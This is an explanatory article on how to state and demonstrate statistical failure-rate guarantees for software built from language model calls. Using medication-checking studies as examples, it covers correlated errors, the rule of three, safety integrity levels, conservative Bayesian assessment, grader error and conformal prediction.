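# Statistical guarantees for safety-critical systems built from unreliable model calls

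## What does a statistical guarantee for a system of model calls say?

A statistical guarantee for a system of model calls is an upper limit on how often the system fails, together with the conditions under which that limit holds. A *model call* is one request to a language model and the response it returns. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Engineers now build software that makes many model calls and acts on the responses, and some of that software does work where a mistake can injure someone. Any single call can go wrong, so people who want to depend on such software need a guarantee for the whole system.

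The running example is software that checks medication orders. Liu, Ding and colleagues tested such a checker on 213 prescriptions from a teaching hospital in China (*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, 2026). For each prescription, their program looked up the drugs' package inserts and sent that text and the diagnosis to an open model, Qwen3-14B, which listed possible problems for a pharmacist to accept or dismiss.

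### Why calls vary and why they err

At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token, repeating a request often returns different text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0 for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small and by now old models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison 2025) traces the variation mainly to server load. Servers handle requests in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. Batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one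 is chosen. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one such change early in a long chain of thought can alter all the reasoning that follows.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness that designers add on purpose from the randomness of the system that runs the model. A guarantee has to cover both, because the user gets one draw from the combined process. Callers cannot always reduce the deliberate randomness by lowering the temperature. Some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0 (*M-GATE*, 2026), and Anthropic's interface returns an error if a caller changes the temperature of Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

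Variation is different from error, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had an expert clinician grade a checker built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, using the records of 277 patients in north-west England. Of the 178 failures they counted, 25 came from wrong facts and 153 from misjudging the situation. The model mistook two strengths of ramipril for an accidental duplicate, when the prescriber had combined them because no single tablet provides 3.75 mg. It also advised restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier. Some factual errors recurred as well. In three cases the model misidentified the heart drug Monomil XL, each time as something different, so asking again would probably have produced another wrong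 answer.

### The five parts of a guarantee

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual engineering definition of software reliability, the probability of running without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. For AI algorithms, it suggests counting calls instead of hours. A system of model calls needs a fuller definition that specifies five things: the event whose probability is bounded, the population of uses, the source of randomness, the assumptions, and the confidence level.

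The event is whatever counts as a failure. Normand and colleagues' checker raised a flag for all 206 patients who had a medication problem, a sensitivity of 100%. In the same run, it was fully right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), meaning that it identified every issue and proposed a suitable remedy, or raised no flag where none was needed.

A *failure rate* is the probability that the system gives a wrong or unsafe output on one use drawn from a stated population of uses, so it can change when the population does. Liu and colleagues' checker caught all 62 faulty prescriptions in its sample, but none of the 62 involved a clinically significant drug interaction, so the result is no evidence about interactions. There is some reason to worry about them, because eight of the ten prescriptions on which the checker asserted something false had a falsehood about interactions. Other studies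 used test cases less like those in a working pharmacy. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, took their 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a pharmacists' competition. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* used 91 constructed error scenarios, on which a pharmacist working with a model reached 61% accuracy. A pharmacist working with a model reached 97.2% in Liu and colleagues' sample. The models and tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, and a hospital with a different mix of patients could not assume either number.

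A probability is meaningful only if something is random. In the medication checker, at least the incoming prescription and the model's response are random. Normand and colleagues repeated their runs ten times on identical inputs. Patients the checker flagged at first were flagged again 96.4% of the time, but patients it passed at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. A failure rate averaged over both prescriptions and responses can hide patients on whom the checker is nearly always wrong.

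Those repeat runs also show that the labels depended on the run under test. The clinician saw the checker's output while grading it, which tends to make a grader agree with it. Liu and colleagues avoided this by keeping their senior pharmacists blind to the checker's output. The published 95% interval for sensitivity, 98.2% to 100%, was calculated correctly but assumes independent labels. The study's own estimate is that a fresh run would flag about 199 of the 206 patients with problems, a sensitivity of about 96%, which is below that interval. Most guarantees also assume that someone drew the test cases independently from the population of interest, and that nobody changes the model or the prompt afterwards.

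The *confidence level* is how often a procedure for computing a bound would give a true bound if the test data were collected many times. For a checker that caught 62 of 62 faulty prescriptions, Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 94.2% to 100% for the catch rate, so the data are compatible with a checker that misses 5.8% of faulty prescriptions. Here 95% is the confidence level of the method, and 94.2% is the lower bound on the catch rate.

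Now suppose a vendor advertises a checker as "99.9% reliable". The 213 prescriptions in the Chinese study were a 0.1% sample of two months' work, so the hospital handled roughly 213,000 in that time, and one failure per thousand would come to about 213 failures. Are those missed overdoses or needless alerts? The slogan leaves it open. A version with all five parts would run like this:

> The probability that the checker raises no alert is at most 0.1% for a prescription drawn at random from those with an error of indication, dose or duplication that this hospital will issue next quarter. This probability accounts for both the draw of the prescription and the sampling of the model's response. The bound assumes that the hospital drew its test prescriptions independently from the same population, that pharmacists labelled them correctly without seeing the checker's output, and that the model,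 prompt and drug database stay as tested. The procedure that produced the bound gives a true bound in at least 95% of repetitions of the test.

With 62 of 62 faulty prescriptions caught, the figure in that statement should be 5.8%, not 0.1%. The next section covers how many error-free cases a bound of 0.1% requires. Under that wording, the vendor could also lower the figure without changing the software, by counting missed errors per prescription of any kind instead of per faulty prescription. The 5.8% is then multiplied by the share of prescriptions that are faulty, which gives 1.7% at the 29.1% found in the sample and 0.3% at a clinic where one prescription in twenty is faulty.

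### Independence and the effective number of votes

Independence is the assumption that needs the most careful checking. Failures are *independent* when knowing that one call failed does not change the probability that another fails. If two checkers each miss 5% of faulty orders, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25% of faulty orders.

*Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly two calls tend to fail on the same inputs. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed after scoring each failure as 1 and each success as 0, so it is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for calls that always fail together. For two calls with the same failure rate p,

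P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

At p = 5% and ρ = 0.3 this gives 1.7%, nearly seven times the figure under independence.

The same ρ limits what a crowd of calls can add. Average the 0/1 scores of n calls. If the calls are independent, the variance of that average is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of the n correlated ones:

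n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, ten calls are worth 10/3.7 = 2.7 votes. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is 3.3, so the eleventh through the millionth calls together add about 0.6 of a vote.

Measured correlations are in this range or above it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) put 1,000 language-inference questions to nine models from seven families and found a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas Kohli expected fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations used to label goods for online shops, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 across families.

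The effective number of votes is calculated by matching one variance to another, so these figures should not be read as accuracies. The SynthAVE panel still beat all its members, while Kohli's panel scored 72.0% against 71.8% for its best single model. The figures also don't give the probability that the majority is wrong or that every member fails at once, which a safety engineer usually wants to know.

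### Errors in a chain

Many systems run calls in sequence, for example to read the order, look up the drug, work out the dose and draft the alert. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) say that critics of language models applied this calculation to single tokens and concluded that long outputs must go wrong. They object that the calculation treats all tokens alike, when only about 9% depend on distant context, and that errors cluster because the text after a bad commitment stays consistent with it. Their paper synthesizes other people's findings and does not jointly measure the rates in its model, so it offers no replacement for the 37%. The point about clustering is still sound, because when the same number of failures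 is concentrated in fewer runs, more runs have none.

The *union bound* gets around the question. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, whatever the dependence between them. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, sets the two rules side by side for a chain that works only if every step works. Under independence its success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. Without independence it lies somewhere between one minus the summed failure rates and the success rate of the worst step. For 100 steps at 99%, that means anywhere from 0 to 99%, which is useless. But let each step fail once in 10,000 uses, and the union bound limits total failure to 1%, against 0.995% under independence. Giving up the assumption costs almost nothing there. (The step rates do have to come from the kind of input that each step meets inside the chain, which may differ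 from the input in a separate test of that step.)

The guarantee for redundant checks, by contrast, depends heavily on whether their misses are independent. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of faulty orders, and harm follows only if both miss. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.01% of faulty orders. Without that assumption, the two rates guarantee only that both miss at most 1%, which is the same bound a single check gives.

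### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea of buying reliability with redundancy goes back to von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that the mathematician gave in 1952 and published in 1956. His components were idealised switching elements, each misfiring with probability ε. He ran three copies of a machine and fed their outputs to an element that reports the majority, and which itself misfires with probability ε. If each copy errs independently with probability at most η, the voted output errs with probability at most

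ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each copy errs 1% of the time and the majority element errs 0.1% of the time, the final output is wrong about 0.13% of the time. This rate cannot fall below 0.1%, because nothing corrects the majority element's own errors. Repeating this construction throughout a large machine keeps the error rate low and stable only if ε is below 1/6. At or above that threshold, the output's error rate approaches 50%.

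Von Neumann's rigorous version of the construction needed ε below 0.73% and tripled the number of parts with every layer, so a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. His alternative avoided this exponential growth by carrying each signal on a bundle of about 20,000 lines. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later rigorously proved that the overhead needs to grow only logarithmically with circuit size, as *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) recounts.

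All of this assumes that malfunctions are independent. Von Neumann made that assumption for simplicity and remarked in the same passage that dependence is "a good deal more realistic". He also gave a union bound for a single vote that doesn't require independence, ε + 3η, which he called "valid in all cases". For the three copies above, the bound is 3.1%, about three times the error rate of one copy.

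Engineers have five main techniques for building on model calls. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold for including answers in a set of candidates. The set misses the right answer no more often than a chosen rate, provided that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. Self-consistency voting asks the same model a question several times and takes the most common answer. N-version redundancy gives one task to different models, or to separately written programs, and compares the results. A verifier cascade passes each proposed answer through a series of checks, any of which can reject it. A runtime monitor checks the system as it runs and can warn, block or hand over control. The strongest guarantees claimed for voting, redundancy and cascades come from multiplying small error probabilities together,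 as von Neumann did with his three copies. That step is valid only to the extent that the calls fail independently.

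## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

A clean test result still leaves room for failures. Suppose a medication checker misses a share p of faulty prescriptions, and a hospital tries it on n of them, drawn independently from the population it cares about. The checker catches all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

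(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 0.05, because any larger p would make a clean result even less likely. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p this is almost exactly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call the shortcut p ≈ 3/n the *rule of three*. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

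Liu and colleagues' checker caught all 62 faulty prescriptions in its sample, which supports a one-sided upper bound of 4.7% on its miss rate at 95% confidence. (Their published interval extends to 5.8% because it is two-sided, with half of the 5% error assigned to the other end.) Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require testing nearly 3,000 faulty prescriptions with none missed. If 29.1% of prescriptions are faulty, as in the sample, finding that many would mean reviewing about 10,300 prescriptions. The hospital issues that many in three days, but its pharmacists would have to label them all.

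*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions for using this arithmetic. The tests must be independent trials, the testers must detect every failure and raise no false alarms, and future inputs must have a distribution "identical" to that of the tested inputs, not just similar.

### What one failure costs

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* applies the same reasoning to tests with failures. If k of n tests fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the p that solves

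Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures, and with k = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. The two-sided version puts 2.5% on the right and finds a lower limit in the same way, from the probability of k or more failures.

One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. Supporting a 0.10% bound takes about 4,740 tests in total if one fails, 6,300 if two fail, and 7,750 if three fail.

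Those totals are valid only if the hospital chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose it planned 2,995 tests, had one failure, and then decided to continue to 4,740. A checker whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% could then pass at either 2,995 or 4,740 tests. Its total chance of passing is about 7.6%, so the real confidence level is about 92%. If the engineers respond to the failure by rewriting the prompt, they have a new checker, and strictly the testing has to start again from zero.

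### The rates that safety standards require

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits the probability of failure per demand for functions that act only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, and the rate of failure per hour for functions that act continuously. The ranges in the table come from a chart by the manufacturer PR electronics, and the amounts of failure-free experience come from Ladkin and Littlewood.

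| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

A determined test team could complete the tests in the per-demand column, but the last entry in the hourly column is 34,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood also find it odd that the standard sets a numerical target for a safety function but recommends development methods for the software inside it, rather than requiring developers to demonstrate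 that the software meets the target. They know of very few cases in which developers demonstrated the number to assessors.

The aviation figure is lower again, at one occurrence of each catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of one accident per 10 million hours, shared among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. At that rate, a given condition has about a one-in-ten chance of ever occurring in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The paper quotes the requirement with the words "excluding software faults", so the figure did not cover software, the part that is hardest to test. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US regulator's guidance, treats such numbers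 as a supplement to engineering judgement and relies on "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting design errors.

### Why testing alone falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

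Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the other side, by asking what a clean record is worth. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t = t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and even odds of a billion hours without failure require observing a billion first. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the system can get better odds, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that opinion. In the paper's example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median life of a million hours must more or less believe in that median before testing.

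One way to try to shorten testing is to extrapolate with a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as testers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The logarithms of these probabilities, plotted against the number of bugs removed, lay close to a straight line. For a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target is equivalent to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches that level after 23 bugs are removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent faults early, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

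All such forecasts also assume that rare failures follow the same pattern as common ones. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the falling rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars, and accept extrapolating it for planning but not as a safety claim. With a language model, a tester could estimate how often each of a thousand prompts fails, fit a curve to the worst of them, and use it to estimate how often the worst of a million would fail. Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. The forecast is good only if the untested prompts follow the same curve. If the model always misreads a particular drug name and no test prompt contained it, the test data would give no warning of that failure.

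Running the tests takes less time for a medication checker than for a flight controller. If a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years falls to 1.32 years for a system that gets one input a day, because each test covers a day of operation. Model calls can also run in parallel. But somebody has to judge each answer, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than running the program. At one minute per prescription, one pharmacist could grade 3,000 cases in 50 hours and 30,000 in 500. Demonstrating a bound of 10⁻⁹ per prescription takes three billion cases, or about 28,000 working years of grading.

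Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The question then is whether the apparatus that runs and grades the tests can be trusted. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which they had never proposed. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

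Building a system from two parts and multiplying their failure rates reduces the testing needed only if someone can show that the parts fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022) report in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the targets at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant were 10⁻³ failures per demand for the software-based primary protection system and 10⁻⁴ for the hardwired secondary one. The product of the two, 10⁻⁷, is the figure Littlewood and Strigini give for the plant's protection system. Testing the parts separately against their targets takes 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free demands, while testing the pair as one system against 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million.

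### Counting what the assessor already knows

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a cautious way to use well-founded prior opinions. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a probability distribution over all possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a whole distribution, and when the tests produce no failures, the unjustified parts can determine the result. The conservative version starts from a statement that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Its result is the lowest confidence that any distribution fitting this statement gives after it is updated with the test results.

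Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst distribution has only two points. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below a required bound b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence in the better rate ε. All the belief in a good system sits at ε, the worst rate that still counts as good. All the doubt sits at b, where a bad system is hardest to catch.

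They apply this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the usual calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a car does no worse. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

The same formula works for a medication checker with a required bound of 0.1% and a hoped-for miss rate of 1 in 100,000. With 90% prior confidence that the checker meets the hoped-for rate, about 750 clean tests give 95% confidence in the bound. With 50% prior confidence it takes about 3,000, which is no fewer than with no prior at all, and with 10% it takes about 5,200. No number of tests can support a bound below the hoped-for rate. Failures also increase the amount of testing needed. After one fatality, Zhao and colleagues'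 method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian analysis that starts with all rates equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues would base the 90% on a simple safety subsystem, built without machine learning and verified by conventional means, that backs up the learned driving software. A bare model call has no such backup. Normand and colleagues estimate that a rerun of their checker would catch only about 96% of patients with problems, which is a reason to start with a low θ.

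Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the related problem of predicting future operation from a record with or without failures. For the checker with 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, their result gives at least a 94% chance that 3,000 clean tests will be followed by another 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put that chance at 50%. The difference comes entirely from the prior and the assumption that each case is an independent draw with the same failure rate.

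### Tests that pass or fail together

Salako and Zhao drop the independence assumption. They use a model with two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean tests in a row is then

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ = x, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all n is again (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ = 1, the tests all pass or fail together, and the probability is 1 − x for any n. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

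Few assessors would assume λ = 1, but the result also holds if an assessor gives any nonzero probability to positive correlation. As the number of clean tests grows, the conservative confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. It falls because a good system with a small positive failure rate should eventually fail at something, so a very long clean record starts to suggest that the system could not have failed the test, perhaps because the cases were too easy or the grader missed the failures.

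A second paper, Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes an exception for software that may have no faults. If the assessor assigns a 70% probability to the software being fault-free and 5% to test results being positively correlated, confidence levels off at about 93% instead of falling sharply. Salako and Zhao think this is plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for driving software that depends on machine learning, and a language model clearly belongs in the second category. They also show that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than one with none, since scattered failures are evidence against clustering. A hospital can get part of that reassurance more easily by mixing known wrong outputs into those its pharmacists grade and counting how many they catch.

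Running the same prompts again is the easiest way to produce correlated tests. Suppose a hospital runs 300 faulty prescriptions through its checker ten times each and sees no misses in 3,000 calls. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. But if the checker always misses a certain 1% of faulty prescriptions, there is a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that a sample of 300 contains none of them, and repeating the calls doesn't change that chance. Without further assumptions, the bound is therefore 1%, based on the 300 distinct prescriptions.

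Engineers at the job-search company Indeed calculated how much repeated runs narrow a confidence interval for average accuracy. With k runs per prompt, the interval's width is multiplied by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. This is another form of the effective number of votes. The factor never drops below √ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten runs per prompt narrow the interval by 26% and unlimited runs by 29%, whereas ten times as many prompts would narrow it by 68%. In Indeed's benchmark data, ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.9, so the engineers recommend a pilot run before running repeats. Repeats are still useful for finding prompts on which the model sometimes fails, as Normand and colleagues' reruns did.

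### Errors by the grader

Every bound so far assumes that the grader is right. Let f be the grader's false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and t its true-accept rate, the share of correct answers it accepts. If the system fails at rate p, the grader reports failures at rate

r = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − t),

which rearranges to

p = (r − (1 − t)) / (t − f).

If 10 of 10,000 answers are wrong and the grader has f = 10% and t = 99%, it rejects 9 of the wrong answers and about 100 of the correct ones. The reported failure rate is then 1.09%, eleven times the true one. The formula recovers the correct 0.1% only if t is known very precisely, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in t moves the estimate by slightly more than the whole failure rate. Measuring t to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 correct answers with human labels. The hospital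 could have used that much labour to test the checker directly many times over.

People would have less to check if they reviewed only the answers that the grader rejects. This removes false alarms but not misses. If the grader's false-accept rate is f, n tests with no failures found support a bound of about 3/(n(1 − f)) on the failure rate, so at f = 10% the hospital needs about 3,300 tests instead of 3,000. That increase is small, but it is enough only if f is 10% for the errors this checker makes. If the grader is another language model that misidentifies Monomil XL in the same way, f is close to 100% for those errors, and running more tests will do little to expose them.

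The hospital could also have people label a random sample and use a model judge's verdicts on a much larger set to make the estimate more precise. Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. With unlimited verdicts, the best weighted combination of labels and verdicts needs 1 − R² times as many human labels as using labels alone, where R is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the model errs on 1% of answers, and the judge catches every error but also rejects an equal number of correct answers, so it too is wrong 1% of the time. R² is then 0.495, and the judge reduces the number of labels needed by just under half. If the judge's error rate stays at 1% but half of its mistakes are missed errors, the reduction drops to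 about a quarter.

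## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a model's answer?

Testing measures how often a system gives a wrong answer. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of labelled examples to replace the system's single answer with a set of answers. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the idea in the late 1990s. The engineer picks an *error level* α, and the guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

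*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the conformal guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and for any sample size.

### Setting the threshold

The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, needs a *calibration set* of labelled examples that were not used in training the model. Suppose a medication checker sorts each prescription into one of four categories: no problem, wrong dose, wrong indication or duplicate drug. The procedure has four steps.

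1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits badly. For multiple-choice questions, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, use one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
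4. For a new question, keep every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 labelled prescriptions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the checker keeps every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the model gives 55% to "no problem", 30% to "wrong dose", 10% to "duplicate drug" and 5% to "wrong indication". The set then consists of "no problem" and "wrong dose", and a pharmacist has to choose between them.

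The proof requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which independent draws from one population always are. The correct answer to the new question has a score too, although nobody knows it yet, and the set contains the correct answer exactly when that score is at or below the threshold. Now rank all 100 scores together. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, assuming no ties. It falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100. In general it is

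⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, which instead affects the size of the sets. If the scores were random noise, the checker would still meet its guarantee, but it would be useless, because each of the four categories would stay in the set with 90% probability and the average set would contain 3.6 of them.

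### What one calibration set delivers

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new prescription. But a hospital may use the threshold from a single calibration set for months. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. For continuous scores, it is Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

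In the example, this distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About one calibration set in twenty will give the hospital a true miss rate above 15.3%. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%.

A hospital that wants to bound the miss rate at a stated confidence level can use a higher threshold, though this makes the sets larger. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, four calibration examples lie above it. The Clopper–Pearson calculation for four failures in 99 gives an upper bound of about 9% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence.

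Low error levels require many labelled examples. When α is below 1/(n + 1), the threshold in step 3 would be the (n + 1)-th smallest of n scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. An error level of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 labelled examples. At that size the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one mislabelled prescription could push it close to 1, and nearly every set would then contain all four categories.

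Even with perfect labels, those 9,999 examples leave a 37% chance (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹) that the true miss rate is above 1 in 10,000. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 29,956 examples, the same as the number of failure-free tests the same bound requires, so conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

### Answers in free text

A checker that writes alerts in its own words has no fixed list of categories to score. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that instead builds a set of responses by sampling from the model. It adds each response to the set unless the response's estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already there. The program stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or when it reaches a maximum number of samples.

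The procedure has three thresholds, and the engineers use the calibration set to find which combinations are safe. For each combination, they count the calibration questions on which the final set has no acceptable response. They then use the binomial sum from the Clopper–Pearson interval to compute how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were α. The combination passes if this probability is small enough after a correction for having tried many combinations. The engineers can use any combination that passes, so they choose one that gives small sets with few wasted samples. The set then contains an acceptable response for at least a share 1 − α of new questions, with 95% confidence in Quach and colleagues' experiments.

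Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with a limit of 20 samples. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets less than half as large as those from a rule that always drew the same number of samples.

Sampling more helps only if the model sometimes gets the question right. If every response to every question had an independent 50% chance of being correct, seven samples would bring the failure rate below 1%. If the model instead always answered half the questions correctly and never answered the other half correctly, the failure rate would be 50% with either one sample or 20. The benefit of more samples depends on the *per-question success probability* q, the chance that one fresh call to a given model answers a given question correctly.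 At q = 1%, all 20 samples fail 82% of the time. For a drug name that a model keeps getting wrong, such as Monomil XL, q may be close to zero.

The error level therefore cannot be lower than the share of questions for which none of the 20 samples is acceptable. If an engineer asks for a lower level, no combination of thresholds should pass and the method returns nothing, which is useful to know before deployment.

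"Acceptable" also depends on the grader, which can be a person or a program. For the X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues used a program that extracts 14 labels from a report, and accepted a response if all 14 matched those of a radiologist's report. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the grader is too strict, meaning that it rejects some good responses but never accepts a bad one. If the grader accepts some bad responses, the bound applies only to what the grader accepts, which may not be good.

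### Unequal errors and abstention

So far every failure has counted the same. *Conformal risk control* bounds the average of any loss that has a maximum value B and never grows as the system becomes more cautious. One prescription may contain several problems, for instance, and the loss could be the share of them that the checker misses. Lowering the threshold for raising an alert can only reduce that share. Angelopoulos and Bates give the rule for choosing the setting: take the least cautious one whose average loss on the calibration set is at most

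α − (B − α)/n.

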